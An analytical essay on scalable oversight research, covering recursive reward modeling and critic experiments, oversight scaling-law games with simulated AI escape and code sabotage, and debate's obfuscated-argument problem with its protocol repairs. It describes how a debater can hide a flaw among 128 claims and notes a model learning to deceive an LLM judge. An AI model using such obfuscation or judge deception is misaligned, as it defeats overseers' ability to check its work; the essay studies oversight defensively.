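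A second layer is much harder to test. In the bridge example, A₂ assesses engineering reports and then helps the engineer evaluate A₃, which writes them. To show that A₂'s help matters, the researcher needs reports that the engineer can judge with A₂ but not with A₁, and someone has to know which of those reports are sound. A₂ must also have learned from evaluations that people made with A₁'s help, or the experiment has only one layer with a better helper. The researcher therefore has to train three models in sequence, and probably several more whose evaluators had less help, for comparison.

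Tasks with room for even one layer are hard to find. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then score the result. Bowman and colleagues, at Anthropic, used questions with known answers instead of expert scoring. They hired five people to answer 100 specialized exam questions and another five to answer 100 questions about QuALITY stories, with five minutes for each.

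Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group for doing too well without help. On the exam questions, the excluded participant was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the other four. On the stories, the figures were 89 and 49 percent. The exclusions are reasonable, since the design requires people who lack something the model can supply, but they leave four people per task. An experiment with two layers of help would need several such gaps in ability, one above another, on the same questions.

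The remaining participants could chat freely with the model. With its help, they beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 percentage points and the model's score by about 10. The second gain is more interesting, because participants who simply copied the model's answers would only have matched its score. Bowman and colleagues did not train the model on the improved answers, though they thought this was probably possible.

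### Critics that help people find flaws

A few months earlier, OpenAI had tested a more specific kind of help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write critical comments on summaries. OpenAI later cited this work in its plan as an example of recursive reward modeling. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and a comment pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

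People then wrote as many criticisms of a summary as they could, either alone or after seeing eight comments from the model. They found about 50 percent more with the comments, in roughly the same time. Most of the extra criticisms were minor, and people might also have accepted comments that were wrong. To check, Saunders and colleagues had some writers produce misleading summaries and record the flaw in each one in advance. Readers found the recorded flaw 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent with help. The writers judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both conditions, so the help had not made readers noticeably more gullible.

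The comments also lowered people's average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. In recursive reward modeling, the next model would have trained on these assisted ratings. Saunders and colleagues left that step for future work, along with training "critiquers of critiquers". They also trained their critic to imitate human-written comments, without using a reward model. OpenAI's example of recursive reward modeling therefore included neither recursion nor reward modeling, although it did test the assumption that a model can help a person evaluate.

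McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) came closer to the 2018 recipe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a critic, CriticGPT, to review computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and explained each bug. They then rated several critiques of each altered program, which they could judge because they had inserted the bugs themselves. A reward model learned to predict their overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. This is how A₁ is supposed to learn, on a task that people can judge.

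Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80 percent of the time on the inserted bugs and 63 percent of the time on errors ChatGPT had made itself. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each program, but they did not always know the software libraries involved.

Errors that a model makes and people miss are the ones a supervisor would worry about, and neither set of bugs includes them. The inserted bugs were hard to find but artificial, and ChatGPT's own errors got into the test set only because a person had already caught them. McAleese and colleagues did reach some of the missed errors by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, where it identified hundreds of errors. Most of that data was not code, so the critic was useful outside the work it had trained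 on.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. When contractors edited its critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They mostly kept or deleted its comments, and less often added their own. They therefore helped mainly by removing false claims, a modest but useful contribution, since a model trained on false criticism learns to change things that were already correct.

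### What happens over more rounds

Reward modeling is recursive only when the system from an earlier round helps people judge a harder task. Developers often repeat reward modeling on one task, collecting new ratings as the agent changes, and this is easy to confuse with recursion. Even a hundred rounds of ratings on the same kind of summary involve no recursion if people make every rating unaided.

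CriticGPT's training had a little of this. Contractors who inserted bugs tested each one on the current critic and were supposed to keep it only if the critic missed it at least once in three tries. OpenAI replaced that critic twice, so the bugs that an early CriticGPT missed helped determine what later versions learned. This seems a good way to stop weaknesses from persisting, and every round had known bugs to check the critiques against. But McAleese and colleagues pooled the data from all the rounds, so their results do not show whether one version's mistakes reached the next.

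The book-summarization model by Wu and colleagues is the closest thing to a trained system with several levels of recursion. Its results were discouraging because mistakes in lower-level summaries carried into higher ones, and training on the upper levels brought no benefit. But the only help people had in judging the higher-level summaries was the model's lower-level ones. They had no assistant that looked for mistakes, although Leike and colleagues had suggested training agents to do this to keep errors from growing.

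Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested successive rounds of critique, each reviewing the last, without training any of the critics. They started from the idea that judging a critique is easier than writing one. A mathematical proof may be too hard to review, but a critique of it points to the steps that matter. If the same holds for a critique of the critique, people could supervise very difficult work by adding rounds until they reach a critique they can judge.

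The first experiment used 32 college graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. Some participants answered a question. Others read two of those answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. Others then saw two answers and two critiques, and critiqued the critiques. On high-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3 percent for the original answers to 82.5 percent for critiques, 90.6 percent for critiques of critiques and 93.8 percent at the next stage.

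Most of this improvement probably came from putting more people on each question. The last stage took about as much work as seven separate answers, and a majority vote among that many was right 85.9 percent of the time. A vote among people at the second-to-last stage was right 91.2 percent of the time, 2.6 points below the last stage. That difference is less than two questions on the 64-question test. In each of the five subjects that Wen and colleagues tried, critiques of critiques scored zero to four points higher than the best vote that took similar work. Critiquing critiques may help a little, but these results don't establish that critiquing keeps getting easier at each level.

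The same people then judged stacks written by Qwen2.5 language models. The questions were harder, and the models answered them better than the people did. The table gives the percentage of questions the people got right.

| Task and model | Answering alone | Judging the model's answers | Judging its critiques | Judging its critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
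| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger model | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Most of the benefit came from letting people see the model's answers. Adding critiques helped in three of the four settings, but adding critiques of critiques hurt in three. The changes at the highest levels are only a few points either way, so they could be noise, but they don't support adding more levels. Wen and colleagues had also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, even though a supervisor most needs a good critic on the questions the model always gets wrong.

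Models judged one another poorly. When two answers disagreed and one was correct, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave the correct answer 55.5 percent of the time, slightly better than picking one at random. When both were wrong, it gave the correct answer 1.1 percent of the time. It did no better two stages higher in the stack of judges. Such a stack would therefore correct almost none of the errors that two copies share. These models had no training in critique, and CriticGPT suggests that training would help, but its effect on shared errors would still need to be shown.

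The study also differs from recursive reward modeling in that every stage addresses the same question instead of moving on to a harder task. Wen and colleagues thought their method was closer to debate than to splitting up tasks, the category in which they put recursive reward modeling.

### Calculating the odds for a chain of overseers

Because a long chain of trained overseers takes so many resources to build, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how one would perform. In their model, a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They call this nested scalable oversight and list recursive reward modeling as one of the methods it is meant to describe.

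They measured single links of the chain by having language models play four games. One player, the Guard, tries to maintain oversight, and the other, Houdini, tries to escape it. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, a judge tries to pick the correct side. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for sabotage in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop a simulated AI system from breaking out of a company. Engels and colleagues then gave every model an Elo rating for each role, as in chess. If Houdini's rating is d points higher than the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is

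p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

They plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A 400-point gap there means people prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven.

A chain of Guards can help, but each added step is another chance to fail. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage in some game over a Houdini of equal general ability, and has to oversee a system 800 points more capable. If skill in the game rises point for point with general ability, Houdini ends up 400 points ahead and the Guard wins about 9 percent of the time. With four steps of 200 points each, every Guard is 200 points ahead of the system it oversees and wins 76 percent of the time, and all four Guards win 33 percent of the time. With eight steps of 100 points each, every Guard wins 85 percent of the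 time, but all eight win only 27 percent of the time.

Without the initial advantage, a single step succeeds about 1 percent of the time, and splitting it in two makes success slightly less likely. So in this model, chains of overseers help only if overseeing is the easier side of the game. This is close to recursive reward modeling's assumption that evaluating work is easier than producing it.

For a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer, Engels and colleagues estimated that the best chain would succeed 13.5 percent of the time in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. The estimate for Debate was 51.7 percent, but a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. The estimates fall further as the capability gap widens.

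Engels and colleagues calculated these numbers by multiplying the results of separate games, as if the links in a chain were independent. They never ran a chain, and they acknowledge that real links might compound errors or reduce them. The numbers would be alarming if they had been measured on a real safety method, but a calculation that assumes independence cannot settle whether errors compound or shrink, which Leike and colleagues left open in 2018.

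The model also assumes that a system becomes trustworthy once its overseer has won. Catching a backdoor shows that a program is dangerous, but it does not make the system that wrote it a reliable inspector. In recursive reward modeling, training is supposed to make the system reliable, and these games involved no training. The AI systems also acted deceptively only because a prompt told them to. The estimates are more useful for comparing kinds of oversight than as odds of success. They suggest, for example, that developers should look for tasks on which the overseer starts ahead and gains more from added ability than the system it oversees.

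### Did AI feedback absorb the proposal?

A more favorable account is that recursive reward modeling was adopted so widely that nobody needed a separate name for it. Models now supply rewards for training other models, as the LLM judge did in DeepMind's debate experiments with AI feedback. Such a judge may also work from a rubric, a written list of criteria that it checks one at a time. An earlier system, itself trained with human feedback, thus helps train a later one.

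A rubric divides up evaluation much as the helpers for the fantasy novel did. It also has the same weakness, because nothing constrains how a model handles what the rubric omits. If the engineer writes a rubric for bridge assessments and doesn't think to include the grade of steel, the judge will not penalize a model for ignoring page 143.

But reward models were already supplying rewards for other models before 2018. Recursive reward modeling added help for the person whose judgments train the reward model, whereas an LLM judge usually replaces that person. In the proposal, A₁ points out page 143 to the engineer, and she decides how much it matters. When a judge's score goes straight into training, nobody makes that decision about the individual report. People still influence the result by training the judge and writing the rubric, but they do both before seeing the report.

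Leike and colleagues did expect the person's share of the work to shrink, as a defender of the absorption account could point out, but only once users were confident that the automated systems could do the work. In their comparison with a company, the user still takes part at every level, including teaching managers how to evaluate their staff. Replacing the person with a judge because human ratings are slow and expensive skips the step in which the person finds out whether the judge can be trusted.

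There is also a technical reason to leave out the assisted human judge. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries, one using the model's own score for how likely each was to contain a flaw and the other using its written critiques after people had checked them for validity and severity. The score picked better summaries, and the difference did not shrink in larger models, though the critiques did better on two of the four artificial tasks, adding numbers and reading comprehension. The model apparently had information about summary quality that its critiques left out. A developer who relies on an assisted person instead of using the score directly loses whatever the model can't explain to that person.

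She can't check the score either. It might reflect a subtle error in the summary, or only a writing style like a careless author's. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that a model without robust alignment may bring hidden biases to its evaluations, or that a more powerful model may exploit it. DeepMind saw something like the second problem when its model learned to deceive an LLM judge while its accuracy fell. The original proposal tried to prevent this by having people keep giving feedback during training, so removing them also removes the intended remedy.

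AI critics that advise human raters are therefore much closer to the proposal than LLM judges are. A company whose raters use last year's model to find flaws in this year's, and which trains on their ratings, is practicing a small part of recursive reward modeling, even if it doesn't use that name. LLM judges and rubrics look more like a cheaper form of ordinary reward modeling. Developers who had never read the 2018 paper could have arrived at them because they wanted more ratings than people could provide.

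### An early success that didn't preserve the name

Being easy to test was not enough to sustain recursive reward modeling. Researchers could test its first layer as early as they could test debate, and the results were better. In 2022, the AI critiques studied by Saunders and colleagues helped people find planted flaws, while that year's two human debate studies found no significant benefit. Two years later, CriticGPT did better than paid reviewers on a commercially important task. Leike co-wrote both critique papers, but the introduction to the CriticGPT paper cites debate as earlier work and never mentions recursive reward modeling. It calls the new method "scalable oversight".

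The test was easy because a single critique leaves out recursion, the distinctive part of the proposal. Saunders and colleagues presented AI help for human evaluators as an idea common to amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling, so their success supported all three equally. A prompted debate, by contrast, already has two opponents and a judge, so researchers learn something about debate in particular even from a disappointing result. Researchers who wanted to improve on a single critique could work on better critics, as McAleese and colleagues did, without building the next layer of recursion.

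The next layer had also become less urgent for OpenAI by then, because Leike had changed his goal. His plan no longer depended on whether errors grow over a long chain, so there was less reason to run an expensive experiment to find out.

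## The obfuscated arguments problem and the repairs to debate

Debate had also run into a serious problem in 2020, before anyone tested it with language models. At OpenAI, Barnes was running debates in which people who knew physics argued over physics problems, and judges hired online, who knew little physics, picked a winner. She told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for these debates. The debaters tried to win by any means they could, and when a dishonest debater succeeded, the researchers changed the rules.

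Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes the tricks dishonest debaters used and the rule that answered each. Dishonest debaters avoided giving precise answers, so the new rules made both sides state explicit claims and choose one to argue over next. Dishonest debaters also made vague statements and settled the meaning later, when they knew which meaning would help. Cross-examination addressed this by letting a debater question a copy of its opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it has to commit to a meaning or risk a contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

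Even after all of this, a dishonest debater could still build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying. Irving and others had warned years earlier that playing debate well might sometimes take too much computation. The new finding was that people could create this problem in ordinary language, and that the result looked much like honest play.

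### An argument with one hidden flaw

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false conclusion, F. She picks a statement A that seems to both debaters as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Together these claims imply F, so at least one of them is false. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because logicians count an if-then statement with a false condition as true. Neither debater knows whether A is true, so Bob doesn't know which claim to attack.

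Alice can defend each of the two claims in the same way, with a new statement for each. She then has four claims, and after seven rounds she has 128, of which exactly one is false. Bob may be certain that F is false because he worked it out another way, but neither he nor Alice knows which of the 128 claims is false.

The judge hears Alice say that the argument is sound and Bob say that it contains a flaw he can't locate. If she checks a claim at random, it will be true 127 times out of 128. Now suppose that Alice is honest and her 128-step argument is sound, but Bob falsely insists that it contains a flaw. The judge hears the same exchange, and every claim she checks is true. If she sides with Alice in both cases, she accepts false conclusions, and if she sides with Bob, she rejects every long argument. Random checking won't help much, since she would have to check 116 of the 128 claims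 to have a 90 percent chance of finding the flaw.

The honest arguments about physics did not look much better than the dishonest ones. Two of the honest arguments had reached about 30 claims each with less than half the argument written out. On claims simple enough to judge, the debaters' widest disagreement was between 96 percent and roughly 100 percent confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident for the honest side to win, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

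In the comments on the post, a reader suggested that Bob could argue that Alice was using a kind of argument that could easily hide a flaw. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that Bob might be relying on a physicist's sense that one approach feels messier than another, which he could not justify to a layperson.

The evidence for this was informal. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in the arguments. They also thought people might not be naturally good at this tactic, in which case trained models could make the problem worse.

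### What was left of the 2018 guarantee

Under the 2018 theorem, a debate could settle any question in PSPACE before a judge with limited computing power. Cross-examination extended this to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose supporting arguments are exponentially long. Both results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had never expected real debaters to have that, but they had hoped a capable model could use its own concepts to find its way through an enormous argument without reading all of it.

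They now called this hope overly optimistic. If the debaters can compute for only a polynomial number of steps, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. These are roughly the conclusions that have a complete proof of manageable length, which a checker with access to random numbers can verify. Such questions don't need an elaborate debate, because both sides could write out their proofs and a model trained to imitate a human could check every line.

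Robust arguments are easier to check because they stay valid unless many of their steps are wrong. Suppose a conclusion fails only when at least a quarter of its 128 steps are false. If it does fail, ten random checks will miss every false step at most about 5 percent of the time. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument short enough or robust enough.

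Often this is because the expert's confidence comes from experience. A model that has studied thousands of bridges might recognize that the engineer's bridge resembles the ones that cracked, but have no chain of reasoning to show her. Barnes told Filan that checking such a rule of thumb in a debate would mean going through all the training data to see whether it had worked. Hidden flaws are also a problem for iterated amplification, in a different form.

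### Writing out every step

The first repair, doubly-efficient debate, is named for two limits on effort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) required that the model arguing for the correct answer use not much more computation than solving the problem takes. They also required that the number of human judgments stay fixed, however much computation the problem needs.

In the simplest form of the protocol, both debaters follow the same procedure, a list of instructions in which some steps require human judgment. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob compares her results with his own and names a step he claims is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If Alice made no mistakes, the step Bob names will be correct, and she wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of training a model to write legal contracts, where a human rater would see a small, fixed number of sentences no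 matter how long the contract was.

Obfuscation fails in this version because Alice has to expand every part of her argument. Barnes and Christiano used the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but factoring it is far beyond anyone's ability. In the older kind of debate, Alice could claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above it, and Bob could not tell which claim was false. In this version, she would have to write out a check of each of the more than 10³⁰⁰ possible factors.

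Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this kind of protocol works in several settings, including one where human judgments vary at random. They also verified their main theorem for that setting in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

The weakness of this repair is how much Alice has to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a model may reach its answer by a short computation in its own terms, while the step-by-step version a human can judge is too long for the model to produce. A programmer defending a large software change would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

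A reader of the 2020 post had suggested a similar scheme, in which the debaters write out full arguments and then quote short passages from each other. The researchers replied that they imagined running debate in practice much like this, but that it would not get beyond MA. Doubly-efficient debate therefore provides a rigorous guarantee for problems whose arguments are short enough to write out, but loses most of what the 2018 theorem seemed to offer.

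### Putting probabilities on the claims

The second repair lets Alice go back to expanding only part of her argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. She also chooses which subclaim to pursue, a choice her opponent made in earlier versions.

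A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A computer draws one combination according to Bob's probabilities and works out whether it makes the original claim true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
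5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.

In the last round, a human judgment replaces the computer's draw. The human judges evidence from a copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate, so Alice can't adapt the evidence to the earlier rounds.

Alice's reward in each round is

r = s(m − p) / ρᵏ.

Here p is Bob's earlier probability, and m is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. Alice's direction, s, is +1 for too low, −1 for too high and 0 for about right. The round number k counts down to zero, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ (explained below) each round. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's. Alice can also win a small opening prize if her answer matches one drawn from Bob's first probability.

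Suppose Alice uses the argument with 128 claims and one hidden flaw. Bob knows that F is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. Alice splits the argument into two halves, and Bob says that exactly one is sound, with an even chance for each. Every combination the computer might draw makes F false, which agrees with his 0, so Alice gains nothing. She then picks a half, which Bob has given a probability of 50 percent. If she knew that this half was sound, she could profit by calling his figure too low, but she doesn't know whether it is.

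When she splits that half, Bob gives each part a 75 percent chance of being sound. This continues until one claim is left, and he gives it a probability of 127/128. If Alice calls that too low, the human will usually find the claim true, and she gains 1/128. One time in 128 the human finds the flaw, and she loses 127/128. Her average gain is therefore zero, so Bob has beaten the argument without finding the flaw. Alice has also missed the opening prize she would have won by honestly answering that F is false.

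An honest Alice with a sound argument can beat a Bob who lies. Suppose he gives her true conclusion a probability of 10 percent. She says that is too low and splits the claim into subclaims. If he gives the subclaims high probabilities, they imply that the conclusion is likely, and she wins at once. If he gives one of them a low probability, she challenges that one at higher stakes. Eventually a human judges a true claim that Bob has called unlikely.

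This works only if Bob cannot spread his lie so thinly across the subclaims that Alice has none to point to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be ρ-stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. So if Bob's figures for the subclaims make a true conclusion look false with probability e, his figure for at least one subclaim must be off by at least e/ρ. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ in the next round, so Alice's potential winnings do not shrink when she pursues that subclaim.

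Their example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. Many studies would have to be flawed to change the majority, and ρ is 4. By contrast, if a conclusion rests on 128 facts that must all be true, a 1-in-128 chance of error in each can make the whole argument fail every time. Judged in a single step, that argument has a ρ of 128.

### What the theorem promises

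The first part of the theorem assumes that the decomposition is stable and that the model can correctly answer every subclaim in it. Whatever Bob does, an honest Alice then wins at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, where d is the number of times she splits a claim. Under the second part, for every possible Alice there is a Bob, with computing power not too much greater than hers, who can hold her average winnings close to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times her share of correct answers.

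This second part does not require stability. The protocol may reject a true argument if it is fragile, but fragility does not help Alice get a false argument accepted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as required for usefulness but not for safety.

They also derive a result about equilibria, pairs of strategies that neither player can improve on by much. In their version, Alice commits to a strategy first, and Bob then responds as well as he can. At any such equilibrium, Alice correctly answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions, as long as the model's knowledge and the argument's stability each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of them.

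For an argument that splits in two seven times, with ρ equal to 2 and ε set at 1 percent, Alice would be right more than 95 percent of the time, provided each condition fails on at most one question in 25,600. The bound on Bob's computation grows with the square of that number, to about 655 million before counting other factors. Checking all 128 facts would be far easier. A trained Bob might need much less computation than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any savings on an argument where every link matters.

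It should save work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims in each step. The number of subclaims must also stay small, because Bob's probabilities cover every combination of answers. With q subclaims, the bound includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, or about a billion for ten subclaims. An argument resting on hundreds of studies would therefore have to be divided over several rounds, and each round would have to be stable.

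Barnes and Christiano had already said in 2020 that a judge could trust an argument if it was short enough or robust enough. Prover-estimator debate keeps that restriction but adds a precise definition of robustness and a proof that robust arguments can win while obfuscated ones lose on average.

Mathematicians know how to re-encode a problem so that there is always plenty of independent evidence. Irving pointed out that this is not an easy way to make every argument stable, because the requirement on the model's knowledge means it would have to know the answers to questions about the re-encoded version too.

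### Training models to play the game

The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him. The proof constructs him by playing Alice against copies of herself and adjusting his probabilities until she can no longer tell, on average, which way they are wrong. In *When Debate Fails*, presented at an AAAI symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to produce both players by ordinary training.

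The experiments used questions about QuALITY stories. Alice and Bob began as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. Bob trained in every iteration to match the judge's verdicts on subclaims, while Alice trained by reinforcement learning in every fifth iteration.

Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 percent. Alice remained almost identical to the untrained model, and her average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 iterations. In one transcript, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to settle, and Bob's probabilities were all near 50 percent even though he could read the story.

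Guan and Hou reasonably conclude that a game can have the right equilibrium without training reaching it. Their abstract also says that the models converged on degenerate strategies, such as exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, but the detailed results mostly show models that barely changed. Training did not reach the equilibrium in the theory, and there is little sign that it reached a different one. At most 100 iterations were planned for the smallest model, so Alice would have had only about 20 updates.

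The theorem's guarantee also didn't cover these models, because a model that can't divide a question into relevant parts doesn't meet its conditions. Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute prover-estimator debate. Their debates were too shallow to test obfuscated arguments, and they had no measure of obfuscation. But Bob had a stronger model's verdicts on which subclaims were true, which he would not have in real use, and he still failed to learn. This suggests that small models are poor candidates for the role.

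The safety case by Buhl and others requires a solution to obfuscated arguments and, separately, exploration guarantees, meaning guarantees that the model will try enough strategies during training to find the good ones. DeepMind's much larger training experiment used an ordinary critic, so it does not show whether a better-trained Bob would learn to estimate probabilities well.

Irving has complained that the oversight experiments since the original work lacked the power to detect obfuscated arguments. He wants more experiments with people and new datasets designed to provoke the problem. For now, the main evidence that debaters will use these arguments comes from the 2020 physics debates.

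### Why theorists could work on the problem

Debate has rules and rewards, and its theory predicts which answer should win when both sides play well. An obfuscated argument is a counterexample to that prediction because it lets a false answer win against an equally capable opponent. Theorists can change the rules, try to prove that the counterexample no longer works, and check each other's proofs.

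The main theorem in the first version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator paper was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and corrected it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead. The July 2026 version lists them as coauthors.

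Complexity theorists had relevant tools before anyone proposed debate for AI safety. An interactive proof is a conversation in which a powerful prover tries to convince a checker with much less computing power. A 1992 theorem showed that such a checker can settle any question in PSPACE by questioning a single prover. Later work applied the idea to delegated computation, in which a weak computer checks the work of an untrusted machine. A specialist in this field could improve a debate protocol without holding any particular view on the dangers of AI.

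The same tools may also make the second debater unnecessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for the kind of computation that doubly-efficient debate covers, where some steps rely on an outside source such as human judgment. This is progress on the problem debate was supposed to solve, but without the competition between two models.

Theorems about a protocol don't settle whether anyone can use it safely. Irving argued about scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. In *Transcript*, published by gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky began with superalignment, the problem of aligning AI much smarter than people. He expected it to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signaled strong disagreement. They then discussed how Resolution's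 work was supposed to help, followed by scalable oversight in depth.

Yudkowsky's opening objection is about the people and organizations that would have to do the work. A better protocol could make their task easier, but they would still have to train the models properly and recognize when the theorem's conditions did not hold. Prover-estimator debate helps somewhat with this, because in theory Alice's average reward falls below a known threshold when training has failed, so a developer could detect the failure without knowing the true answers.

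### Experiments came before the repairs

The repairs cannot have started debate's revival, because the experiments had already resumed. Parrish and colleagues published their two studies with human debaters in 2022, a year before doubly-efficient debate. Michael and colleagues published their tests with GPT-4 in November 2023, the same month as the doubly-efficient paper. By the time prover-estimator debate appeared in June 2025, Khan, Kenton, Arnesen and their colleagues had all published experiments with language models. None of these experiments needed a repair first, because the debates were short and left little room for obfuscated arguments.

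The repairs may have helped keep the revival going, especially at institutions that wanted theory as well as experiments. DeepMind already had doubly-efficient debate when it cited theory as a reason for concentrating on debate in 2025. The repairs' influence on the UK AI Security Institute is less clear, because it published its debate agenda a month before the prover-estimator paper. Irving worked on both, so he may already have had the repair in mind. But the institute also wanted open problems to give to outside specialists, and an unsolved problem suited that purpose.

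## Theoretical objections to amplification and recursive reward modeling

Iterated amplification had its own theoretical problems, some of them raised before the 2018 paper appeared. In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote down his objections to the idea, which he knew from Christiano's blog posts and their conversations, and Christiano inserted replies throughout the text. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real, and the two disagreed mainly about whether anyone could overcome them.

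### Yudkowsky's critique and Christiano's replies

Yudkowsky doubted that a system made of well-meaning parts would itself be well-meaning. Christiano had described to him a large group of people who each work for a single day and pass messages along, with nobody understanding the whole task. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who doesn't know Chinese writes replies in it by following written rules. The system in Searle's room can do something that nobody inside it understands. Similarly, kind people could carry out the steps of a harmful plan because they would not know what the plan was.

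Christiano replied that he had never argued that combining good agents guarantees a good system. In his view, an AI system becomes dangerous when something in it searches hard for the wrong outcome. He wanted to start with weak agents that do not do this, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing a dangerous search, and repeat. He conceded that trustworthy agents might still carry out a dangerous search together, in which case the method would have failed.

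Yudkowsky also doubted that such a group could do difficult work. His example was Hessian-free optimization, a mathematical technique for training neural networks, because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for someone to use it. If each member knows only arithmetic in the morning and has barely grasped algebra by evening, adding members doesn't produce anyone who understands more. Yudkowsky could not see how the group would invent the technique unless its members were blindly carrying out the steps of some other AI program, which nobody would have made safe.

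Christiano saw this as a disagreement about how far people can divide up thinking, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simpler tasks. That was reasonable in 2018, but someone had to run the experiments. The results of Ought's 2020 test were discouraging but inconclusive, and Ought then turned to its product.

Another objection was that amplification has no outside standard of success. Yudkowsky imagined a network whose Go moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Developers could train a second network to immediately produce the moves the first one reaches after running longer, then run the second network for longer and repeat the process. But if running longer stopped helping at some point, the procedure would not reveal it, because nobody checks who won the game. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an unlimited time, but he thought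 this was good enough because he expected people to reach adequate answers eventually.

Yudkowsky liked that amplification imitates people, because this avoids a common problem with rewards. Suppose developers reward an AI system for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy programmer would not add anything like that.

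Real imitations are imperfect, and Yudkowsky argued that their safety depends on how they differ from the original. A copy that is slightly less clever but otherwise the same is probably safe, but one that people merely can't tell from the original could differ in any way they can't detect. Language models now write text that readers often mistake for a person's, which is this second, weaker kind of imitation. In amplification the differences can also build up, because each new model imitates a team that includes imperfect imitations from the round before.

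Yudkowsky added that imitating somebody exactly takes more ability than doing what they do. Playing Go in a master's style so faithfully that a scholar couldn't tell the difference would be harder than beating the master. Developers would therefore need a very powerful AI system before they could start, and some reason to trust it.

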